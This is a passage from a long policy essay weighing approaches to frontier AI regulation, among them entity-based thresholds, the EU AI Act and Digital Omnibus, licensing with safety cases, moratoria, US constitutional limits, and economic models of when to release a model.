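Even with a sound trigger, officials may not use their power to adapt a law in time. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its 2023 threshold, but it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. The Act's incident reporting also has a gap, because its drafters defined a "serious incident" with finished AI systems in mind and did not revise the definition when they added rules for models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that only one of the four kinds of harm listed, serious harm to property or the environment, could plausibly cover the attack on Hugging Face.

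### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by placing duties on large AI developers, whatever models they build. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Their proposal is about who the law covers, and the duties could range from disclosure to supervision as heavy as that of nuclear power stations.

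They compare AI developers to banks. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run, so American law regulates many financial companies as companies. Regulating each drug, by contrast, makes sense because once a drug has left the factory, what its maker does later doesn't usually make it more dangerous. A frontier developer changes its models constantly and runs some of them internally. Its security may also matter as much as anything in a particular model, since a thief could steal a valuable training method without touching a model.

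An entity-based law, which regulates AI developers rather than individual models, should go out of date more slowly because the list of companies that spend billions on AI changes more slowly than the technology, and legislators can follow spending more easily than training methods. It also removes the need to decide when an updated model counts as a new one, which is difficult under the AI Act because the Act targets models. Under an entity-based law, a developer could report any major new capabilities at regular intervals, with extra reports before big decisions.

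Companies might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting their spending among subsidiaries, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and with only five to ten firms at the frontier, this would be easy to spot. Proliferation is a harder problem, because a spending threshold wouldn't cover a small company that can cheaply build a model that helps people make biological weapons. Ball and Ramakrishnan say they have no very good answer to this, though they think the largest developers would still need separate rules.

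SB 53 combines a computation threshold with a revenue test, but it keeps part of the weakness of relying on computation alone. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the revenue test matters only for companies that have trained or begun training a model above the computation threshold. A very large company that kept every model below that threshold would have no obligations under the law, however capable its models were.

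### Digital tape and the internet

Winter and Bullock's main evidence against detailed prediction is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992. Sony had introduced digital audio tape in 1987, and record companies feared that perfect copies would destroy their sales. Congress tried to satisfy everyone. It required manufacturers to build in a system that allowed a digital copy of an original recording but blocked copies of that copy, and to pay a royalty of 2% of each device's price into a fund for the music industry. In return, people could make copies for private use without fear of a lawsuit.

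The Act applied only to devices made mainly for recording music, which excluded computers. Once people could use a computer to copy songs to ordinary blank CDs, they had little reason to buy a recorder with a copying limit or the more expensive "music" discs that carried the royalty. In *RIAA v. Diamond*, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover MP3 players either. The royalty fund held over $5 million in 2000 and was empty by 2015, according to Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026). The Act remained in force, however, and the music industry kept trying to apply it more broadly. DisCo's *The D.C. Circuit Rejects Sweeping Interpretation of Audio Home Recording Act* describes a later case in which a broad reading could have extended the Act to laptops and smartphones.

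Authors Alliance reads this history somewhat differently. Personal computers were already common in 1992, and any technologist could have told Congress that digital music would not stay on music equipment. The Copyright Act of 1976 anticipated later technology much better because Congress had consulted experts for decades. On this account, Congress failed in 1992 more because it didn't understand existing technology than because it forecast badly. This supports Winter and Bullock's call for expertise but weakens their claim that governments can't usefully legislate ahead.

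The comparison with the internet is also a weaker argument for waiting than they suggest. The Act's failure did fairly little harm, resulting in a small royalty and some wasted litigation. Leaving social networks alone may have done more. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* cites surveys in which 3% of users said they trusted the information they saw on social media and 53% thought it had a negative effect on people like them. These surveys can't show how much harm the hands-off policy caused, but they make it harder to call the policy a clear success.

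### Whether dormant powers invite abuse

Libertarian critics object to the preparation itself. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that new technologies provoke wonder, then fear, then legislation that entrenches incumbents and suppresses experiments, and that the general tools of the common law are already adequate. If this pattern is typical, an agency with new staff and unused powers will find reasons to use those powers. Winter and Bullock call this the worry about giving the government a hammer. They admit they can't rule out this outcome, but they think it is short-sighted to keep regulators incompetent, and they want elected politicians to supervise them. They add that most of the measures they list are ways to gather information, which are hard to abuse.

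Jack Clark agrees with every recommendation but is less sure of that last point. He notes in *Import AI 456* that a sufficiently motivated government can use a power far more forcefully than its drafters intended. White House oversight also offers little protection if the White House itself is misusing the power. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broad emergency powers off their list, citing the US government's treatment of Anthropic in a contract dispute. They also suggest that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would first require reliable tests for such refusals.

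Leaving out emergency powers makes the strategy safer but less complete. A government that followed the list exactly might know that a company was about to release a dangerous model, have experts who could confirm it, and still need a new law to stop the release. Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count. A narrow reserve power, with a defined trigger, a short time limit and quick court review, seems better than either a general emergency power or none.

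### Whether preparation becomes an excuse for delay

People who want strict rules now have the opposite complaint, that preparing lets governments look busy while companies carry on as before. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, Bullock discusses the suspicion that his approach is convenient for industry. The suspicion has some basis, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a larger role for CAISI, and some leading companies have asked for audits. This support suggests that the policies place little burden on the companies, though it doesn't make the policies useless.

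Bullock replies that someone who wants stricter rules should still prefer this approach to the status quo. The longer essay argues that a ban on frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, and that its supporters can back these measures while campaigning for more. It also disputes the argument that even a small chance of human extinction justifies strict precaution, on the grounds that restrictions in democracies might not reduce the total risk, since authoritarian states would continue their research, and that powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. But the point about authoritarian states would apply equally to restrictions that a well-prepared government imposed later, so it also counts against the essay's own approach.

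The political reply has some merit, but it assumes that passing a modest law leaves room for a stronger one later. If Congress rarely legislates, a reporting law could satisfy the demand for action for years. Even an enacted law can be delayed. The EU published the AI Act in 2024, amended it in 2026 and does not expect it to take full effect until 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

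Keeping options open has value only if someone eventually decides whether to use them. Winter and Bullock say governments should regulate if the need becomes clear, and they recommend if-then rules in general terms, but they do not propose a specific condition that would require a decision. Legislators could write one into the law, for instance by requiring a public decision within 60 days of an official test that finds a defined capability in an AI system. Without such a condition, it is hard to tell whether a government is preparing or putting off the decision.

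## The case for requiring proof of safety first

Winter and Bullock leave open a decision that strong precaution makes in advance. A developer would have to show that a frontier model is acceptably safe before releasing it, or even before training it, and doubt would count against the developer. Proposals in this direction range from binding standards that don't require approval for each model to a complete halt to frontier development.

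### Why evidence of harm may come too late

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) was an early statement of the case. It described three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not detect them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly to people who will get round the safeguards. The paper concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough and that governments needed safety standards, information about what developers were doing, and some means of enforcement. One option for enforcement was to require a licence to release a model, and potentially to develop one.

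Their definition of a frontier model includes models that *could* have dangerous capabilities, as well as those that do. This makes the definition precautionary, because a rule that covered only models already known to be dangerous would not apply until after training, and perhaps after release.

Governments have usually regulated after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, give the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. This approach works tolerably well when a country can survive the disaster and learn from it. They argue that a country might not get that chance with an AI system that is generally more capable than people. An engineered pandemic, which some readers may find less far-fetched, would also be very hard to reverse.

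A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. At least 30 models had exceeded the EU's computation threshold by June 2025, and none had caused a catastrophe. If every release carried the same independent risk *p*, the chance of 30 releases without a catastrophe would be (1 − *p*)³⁰. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 9.5%, so the record alone can't rule out a risk of nearly one in ten per release. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but they base that judgment on what those models could do. Newer models can do more, so the old record is weaker evidence about them. Waiting for accidents is therefore a poor way to measure the risk, though the arithmetic doesn't show that the risk is large.

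Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but they would bear only part of the loss if a model caused a disaster. Suppose a release would bring society $60 billion in benefits, of which the developer keeps $20 billion, and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so society loses on average. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion, which is less than the $20 billion it gains from the release. The figures are invented, but the gap exists whenever the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. An approval rule gives the decision to someone who does not profit from the release, and requires the developer to disclose what it knows.

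### Binding standards and government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation set out the mildest of these designs in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework addressing five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

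Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, but the government would do more of the work. A regulator would set minimum standards, and its own examiners would test the models and inspect the companies, much as the Federal Reserve keeps standing teams at the largest banks. Accredited private firms might later help check whether developers follow their own frameworks, but the government would always decide whether those frameworks are good enough.

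Each new set of standards would have to protect the public at least as well as the last. This would stop developers from revising their safety commitments whenever they like, as they can under self-regulation. It would also make an overcautious standard hard to undo, although ARI would allow looser technical requirements if better methods achieved the same margin of safety. The regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

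Senior officials could order a developer to stop training, using or selling a model to address dangers that the standards miss. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. This is close to the narrow reserve power missing from Winter and Bullock's list.

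A developer would not need a licence for each model, so the default would remain permissive. But if officials and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, ARI proposes halting further development or deployment until they resolve the dispute. The burden would then be on the developer, and an examiner's objection would work much like a refused licence.

### Approval before release

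A licensing regime would apply that burden to every covered model. The most detailed route to one is in Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which the author posted online in July 2025. Duties to notify the government and share test results would gradually become requirements for permission. The full process would look roughly like this:

1. **Notice.** The developer tells the regulator about a large training run before it starts.
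2. **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities. Independent testers, such as government AI institutes, then run their own tests, perhaps with access to the weights. Some tests take place during training.
3. **Safety case.** The developer submits a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for the proposed release. Nuclear power stations already need one.
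4. **Decision.** The regulator authorises the release, refuses it, or asks for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.
5. **Monitoring.** The developer and regulator watch for unexpected uses. Anderljung and colleagues would repeat the risk assessment whenever significant new information about a model's capabilities emerged.

The safety case is the part that differs most from a disclosure law. Suppose a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. The developer might argue that the model doesn't know enough, and cite a trial in which amateurs using the model did no better than amateurs using a search engine. If the model's users do better, the developer needs another argument. It might argue that its filters block such requests, and would then have to show that skilled testers could not get past them. The regulator can reject any step in the argument.

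This partly answers Larouche and Yu's point that no trial could cover everything a general-purpose model does. A safety case for catastrophic risk covers only a few outcomes and can ignore how well the model tutors or translates. It still does not protect against a danger that neither side thought of.

Aviation and drug regulation offer two examples of how the process could work. According to Mark and Scher, the FAA approves an aircraft's design through a type certificate and its manufacture through a production certificate. Copies of an AI model are identical, so a production certificate would add little. Approving the design would take much more work, because developers keep changing their models and someone would have to decide which changes need new approval. Drugs are tested in stages, which makes an unexpected bad result at the end less likely. A frontier model could go through similar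 stages, with use first inside the company, then by a small group of outside users, then by everyone.

The argument for approval is most persuasive for open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also bypass the built-in safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning (training the model a little further). If officials notice the danger in time, an emergency order like ARI's can shut down a model on the developer's servers, but it can do almost nothing about weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

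### Approval before training

A check at release comes too late if the model has already caused harm inside the company, as in some of the worst incidents of 2026, or if someone has already stolen it. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and a company at the third can probably keep out criminal syndicates and untrustworthy insiders. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached that level.

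Nuclear regulators deal with a similar problem by requiring a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. Belfield would have developers submit a safety case before training, describing the capabilities they expect, their security and their testing plans. The safety case would at first serve as a risk assessment and could later become a requirement for approval, as it already is for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

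A safety case for a model that has not been built will be weaker than one for a finished model, especially if Anderljung and colleagues are right that capabilities appear unexpectedly. The regulator would in effect be approving the developer's precautions.

The regulator would also have to detect secret training runs. Data centres would report their largest jobs, and auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing. Companies that refused to take part could not acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

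All this assumes that frontier training needs so much computation that only five to ten companies can do it. Belfield says the case would be much weaker if better algorithms changed that. Kaplan's disclosure about how little computation most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed suggests that this has started to happen. A regulator could lower the threshold, but each reduction would cover more companies and smaller training runs, which are easier to hide.

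### A moratorium, and Anthropic's delay

The strictest design is a general ban that ends only when certain conditions are met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. This would put the burden of proof on the whole field, but the statement does not say who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

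Anthropic began a limited, voluntary slowdown in November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. The delay was meant to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend), and Amodei said that no incident had prompted it. Smaller-scale research continued, but Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

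The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a six-week pause would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress, not a measurement, but a low figure is plausible when one company delays one stage of its work while its researchers and rivals carry on.

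The delay could still be worthwhile, since six weeks of work on security could be worth far more than two or three days on the calendar. But the estimate suggests that a moratorium meant to gain time would have to cover several companies and at least some research. Mark and Scher discuss one way to restrict research, by classifying sensitive AI findings as the United States classifies nuclear secrets. That would be much more intrusive than licensing a product, and much harder to defend in an American court.

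### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act has some features of these proposals but does not require a license for frontier models. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have duties, such as testing and incident reporting, that are precautionary because they apply before anyone has been hurt. But a developer that has met these duties can release its model without official approval.

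The Commission has to take the initiative if it objects. Its enforcement powers, in force since August 2026, include demanding documents and ordering corrective measures (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). This is weak precaution of the kind the Commission described in 2000, with no general duty to prove safety first.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the duties. The European Commission says most relevant developers have signed it, and its AI Office has held technical discussions with them since 2025 about improving their practices. Signing the code does not create a legal presumption that a developer complies, because only harmonised European standards can do that. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

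The Act's timetable changed in the summer of 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Its main effect was to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The dates are now as follows:

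| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions, including social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models, and most of the rest of the Act |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Every member state should have a regulatory sandbox |
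| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The postponement left the Commission's powers over frontier models unchanged, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had predicted while the law was still under negotiation. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's role. According to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the office alone now supervises an AI system when the same company built both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU mostly gave itself more time. People who want approval before release may be disappointed for a different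 reason, because the Omnibus did not bring the Act any closer to requiring it.

### Whether regulators could judge the proof

Officials would initially know less than the applicant, and Larouche and Yu think this would cause an approval regime for AI to fail. Europe's experience partly supports them. Lawfare reports that the think tank Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Approving every frontier model would take more people than supervising developers after release.

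Supporters of requiring approval can answer that officials know even less under a permissive regime, because developers don't have to explain their models until something has gone wrong. A company that needs approval has a strong reason to help the regulator understand its model. This is true, but the company also chooses what to explain, and an official who can't design a test will struggle to see what is missing from the company's.

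Regulators may also come to serve the industry they supervise. Sceptics can point out that the contributors to *Frontier AI Regulation* included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could afford a licence more easily than a newcomer. The paper says that being listed as an author does not imply agreement with all of it, and a proposal can be sound even if it benefits the people who make it.

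ARI's blueprint includes several safeguards against capture. Developers would pay private examiners through a fund that the regulator runs, and no examiner could earn more than a set share of its income from one developer. Examining teams would rotate, and staff would face limits on moving between examiners and developers. The government would keep doing some of every type of examination so that it could check the private firms' work. These rules address financial and career incentives, but they do less about examiners who learned everything they know about frontier models from the companies that build them.

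### Whether the argument forbids everything

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that the strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, rules out every option, because caution has dangers too. For example, a model that a regulator holds back might have helped to design a vaccine. Expected-value reasoning makes the problem worse, because a large enough possible loss justifies a ban even if its probability is tiny, and an imaginative critic can find a tiny chance of catastrophe in almost any research.

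Regulators can apply the principle more narrowly. Licensing requires that a risk be acceptable, which is a lower standard than proving that it is zero. ARI would base its standards on what models can do and how developers behave, and would exclude "hypothetical or supposed capabilities". Belfield would exempt training runs below the threshold. A legislature could also require anyone who alleges a catastrophic risk to describe how the harm would occur in enough detail for someone to test it.

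These limits work only if the law gives "acceptable" a fairly definite meaning. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they have decades of accident records to check that figure against. No one can estimate the danger of a frontier model nearly as precisely. A licensing decision would therefore depend heavily on judgement, and two careful regulators could reach opposite conclusions from the same safety case.

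### Limits in American law

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraints", which forbid speech before it happens. Requiring a licence to publish model weights might count as one. In the nearest precedent, which Lawfare recounts, the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student, share an encryption program or the paper describing it. A district court held that both the paper and the program's source code were speech, since people can read source code.

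Mark and Scher note that the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, which only machines read. They think weights are more like object code, because nobody discusses a model's parameters one by one. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a model's output isn't protected speech in its own right, although the weaker protection that covers tools for speaking, such as loudspeakers, may apply. The Supreme Court has not ruled on either point.

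Given this uncertainty, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. According to Mark and Scher, courts have required licensing schemes that restrict speech to set clear criteria, decide promptly, allow access to the courts, and make the government justify each refusal. The last requirement conflicts with strong precaution, which makes the developer prove safety. Congress could probably satisfy both by requiring the developer to submit a safety case and the regulator to show where that case falls short of a published standard. The regulator could then not refuse a licence because of doubt alone. Courts might waive the requirements for speech licences if they decided that the law was neutral about what a model expresses.

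A moratorium would be legally riskier. If AI development counts as speech, a ban closely resembles a classic prior restraint, which the government can defend only by showing "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. The same applies to classifying research. In 1979 a district court stopped a magazine from printing an article on how to build a hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published the information. Such damage would probably be harder to show for AI, because its worst dangers are still predictions, while the effects of a hydrogen bomb were already known.

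Licensing would also need a new law. Mark and Scher find that no federal agency has authority over the general capabilities of AI models. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, courts have expected Congress to be explicit when it delegates a decision of major economic or political importance. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the court's rulings leave only a narrow path to federal regulation of open-weight models, the models that most need approval in advance.

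Even with a new law, the agency could take a long time to issue detailed rules. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule. The public then gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or as many as 180 for a complex rule, and a second White House review can take another 90. Together, these steps can take up to eight months in an ordinary case, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Congress can exempt the agency from most of them, but public comment helps protect against regulatory capture.

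### Whether development would move elsewhere

A strict licensing law might lead a company to train its models in another country, and people usually worry that China would gain. Moving achieves little if the law covers every model offered in the country, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act does this for general-purpose models, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But a company can still withhold its model from a country with such a law, as Jonathan Reynolds feared would happen in Britain. That country would then lose the model but keep much of the risk, because a pathogen or computer worm made with it elsewhere could still cross the border.

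Belfield proposes controlling the supply of chips. Many steps in producing advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled goods used in nuclear programmes has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The countries that host those companies could agree to sell advanced chips only to states with a proper licensing regime, and an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could inspect those regimes. The IAEA began in the 1950s with narrow safeguards and now has 178 member states.

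Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which is too long for anyone who thinks dangerous models are close. Export controls on chips also do nothing about model weights already published abroad. The United States is in a better position than most countries to act alone, because many of the leading developers are based there and its law would bind them immediately. The same law in Britain would cover very little frontier development.

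## Can harm from a frontier model be noticed and undone in time?

Requiring approval before release makes most sense if nobody could catch a dangerous model afterward and undo the harm. If people usually could, a permissive regime would bring the benefits sooner and correct its mistakes as it went. A simple calculation shows how much the choice between the two approaches depends on this, and the events of 2026 give rough evidence for the inputs.

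### A two-period calculation

Suppose a developer has finished a model that is dangerous with probability *p*. A safe model brings society a benefit of *b* in each period of use. A dangerous one causes a loss of *h* in its first period, after which everyone learns the truth and the developer recalls it. Over two periods, releasing the model now has an expected value of

2(1 − *p*)*b* − *ph*

because a safe model brings its benefit twice and a dangerous one does its damage once.

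The alternative is to wait for one period. If testers can discover the truth in that time, the developer releases the model only if it is safe, so waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*b*. Releasing now is then better when

*p* < *b* / (*b* + *h*)

If only use reveals the danger, waiting achieves nothing. Officials would face the same gamble a period later, with less time left to enjoy the benefits. The serious alternative is never to release the model, which is worth zero, and releasing now is better than that when

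*p* < 2*b* / (2*b* + *h*)

The table gives the probability of danger below which immediate release is the better choice.

| | Waiting reveals the truth | Only use reveals the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Recoverable harm (*b* = 10, *h* = 100) | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| Permanent harm (*b* = 10, *h* = 10,000) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The second row could describe a loss of 100 that recurs for a hundred periods, even after the model is recalled. Making the harm permanent cuts both thresholds roughly a hundredfold, whereas changing how people learn about the harm at most doubles them. So two people who disagree only about whether the damage is reversible can reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

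The right-hand column also depends on how long the benefits last. If a safe model stayed useful for twenty periods, the threshold for permanent harm would rise from 0.2% to about 2%. The left-hand column would not change, because waiting one period loses only one period's benefit, however long the model stays useful. A developer who expects its model to help cure diseases for decades therefore has a good argument against a ban, but almost no argument against one more period of testing, provided the testing works.

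Real tests miss some dangerous models. If a test never flags a safe model as dangerous, it is worth waiting for in the two-period case only if it detects more than half of the dangerous ones. With twenty useful periods, detecting more than one in twenty is enough, so even a fairly poor test can justify a short delay for a long-lived product.

The calculation assumes that the only options are full release and no release, that *p*, *b* and *h* are known, and that recall works at once. It leaves out the developer's own incentives and rivals who may release a similar model anyway. Because it averages over outcomes, it also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 as no worse than a certain loss of 10. Economists have relaxed several of these assumptions.

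### Whether waiting teaches anything

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, and if it does, some of the industries that adopted it can't switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger as time passes, however few industries have adopted the technology. Each year without a disaster makes the danger seem slightly less likely, so the best course is to adopt gradually, starting in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage.

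Their example assumes a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after twenty years on average. Half of the industries using the technology could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and almost 60 if it adds 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because damage grows with capability, and because a short delay matters little when the future will be so rich. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster progress should instead speed up adoption.

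Forty years sounds absurdly long for software, but it partly reflects slow learning, since twenty years without a disaster lower the estimated danger only from 20% to about 8%. The more useful result is that a company adopts too early when it bears only part of the damage, and the industries that adopt first may be the ones where the public has most to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries use the technology freely and keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until it has a better record. This approach regulates uses, as supporters of existing law also want, but it would ban some of them at first.

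Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that people discover harm only by using a technology. They are more likely to notice it when more of the market adopts the technology. If adoption is reversible, this favours full release at once, sometimes even when the technology is initially expected to do more harm than good, because the value of the information can outweigh the expected loss. Without discounting, Gans's threshold is the one in the right-hand column of the table, although the formula in the January 2024 draft has a minus sign where its proof requires a plus.

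If people can't abandon the technology after adopting it, the damage continues into the second period. With *b* = 10 and a loss of 100 in each period, full release is then best only when the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. At somewhat higher probabilities, partial release is better. At 8%, for example, the developer should start with a little over half the market and expand if nothing goes wrong.

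Both assumptions are true of some harms. A laboratory can test an unreleased model to see whether it helps an amateur make a pathogen, but it can't discover how pupils will change their study habits once everyone has a chatbot. Gans similarly argues that laboratory testing finds direct effects but not how people adapt to them. Gans mostly has familiar dangers in mind, such as misinformation, lost jobs and weaker cybersecurity, and sets aside catastrophic risk.

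The case for learning through use is strongest for social harms, because governments can correct many of them. Catastrophic misuse gives the strongest reason to wait, because laboratory tests can reveal more about it than about social harms, and a mistake may be permanent. It is harder to say which approach suits dangers that depend on many AI systems interacting, because a laboratory may be unable to reproduce them and people may not want to discover them by being harmed.

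### How much risk is worth taking

People can agree on the facts and still disagree about *h*. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. Each year of using it raises consumption at a rate *g* and carries a risk *δ* of extinction. The best policy is to keep using it until

value of a year of life ÷ annual consumption = *g* / *δ*

In the United States, economists value a year of life at around $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the left side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and need extra money less.

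If AI gives 10% annual growth and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the right side is 10. How long it takes to get from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money becomes less valuable as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, a standard alternative, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start in either case.

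Jones admits that the risk figures are made up. The assumption that matters most here is that people choose once and learn nothing along the way, so the paper can't be used to judge whether a pause would be worthwhile. It shows that precise-looking cost-benefit figures for AI can hide a choice about values. Jones also finds an exception to the cautious result. If AI would greatly extend people's lives, a much larger risk becomes tolerable even for cautious people, because lives saved directly offset lives lost.

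Kaivanto considers what a regulator should do with an inconclusive test. The regulator needs a cut-off score above which it blocks a model. The best cut-off depends on the odds that the model is safe and on how harmful it would be to block a safe model compared with releasing a dangerous one.

Suppose 5% of models are dangerous, blocking a safe one causes a loss of 10, and releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 100. Dangerous models score on average one standard deviation higher than safe ones on the regulator's test, so the two groups overlap heavily. The cut-off that minimizes expected loss then blocks about 13% of safe models and 44% of dangerous ones. If releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 10,000, the best cut-off blocks 99.97% of safe models, so the regulator might as well block every model without testing. If the averages were instead four standard deviations apart, with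 the loss still at 10,000, the regulator could release about 84% of safe models and only about one in 700 dangerous ones.

Better measurement can therefore reduce a disagreement that looks purely moral. If a test is worthless, its results can't change anyone's mind, so people block or release everything depending on whether they fear disaster or stagnation. Kaivanto's method assumes that wrongly blocking an intervention and wrongly releasing it both cause finite losses, and that officials can estimate those losses. He doubts that anyone can estimate them for general-purpose models, because the possible uses are open-ended. The method suits a medical product built on a frontier model better than the model itself.

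### Free development up to a hard limit

All these calculations assume that officials know whatever there is to know. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) instead assume that the developer learns privately as its research advances, that it usually wants to go further than the regulator would, and that nobody can undo the research afterwards. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn, how quickly, or whether it will learn anything at all, so Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome.

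The solution is to charge the developer a fixed fee to start, add no charge for further research, and set a hard limit at which it must stop. Below the limit, these rules don't distort the developer's response to bad news. Because the developer is keener than the regulator to continue, any discovery that makes it stop would have made the regulator stop too.

The limit guards against "weak optimism", where the developer is just confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not be. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not give this protection. If the harms of a technology are rare and extreme, each uneventful stage makes the developer a little more confident, and the developer may keep paying the tax until a disaster happens.

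Koh and Sanguanmoo compare their rule to a regulatory sandbox, but Utah's and Britain's sandboxes lift rules for a small trial, whereas this rule sets a boundary for the whole technology. The regime is permissive within that boundary, but a developer needs the regulator's agreement to go beyond it, as it would under prior authorisation.

The regulator should move the limit as it learns more itself, not merely because the developer has become more confident. A regulator without its own experts would have no good basis for moving the limit, which is another reason to hire them early. Deciding what to limit is harder. Koh and Sanguanmoo mention training computation, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models below the usual threshold. A limit on measured capabilities would fit the theory better, provided developers could not manipulate the tests.

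### Capabilities and the speed of legislation

Learning from a model's use helps only if someone can act on the lesson before it is out of date. For METR, an independent evaluator, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the "time horizon" of frontier models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The time horizon of frontier models was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models now reach up to 27 hours, and the figure is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

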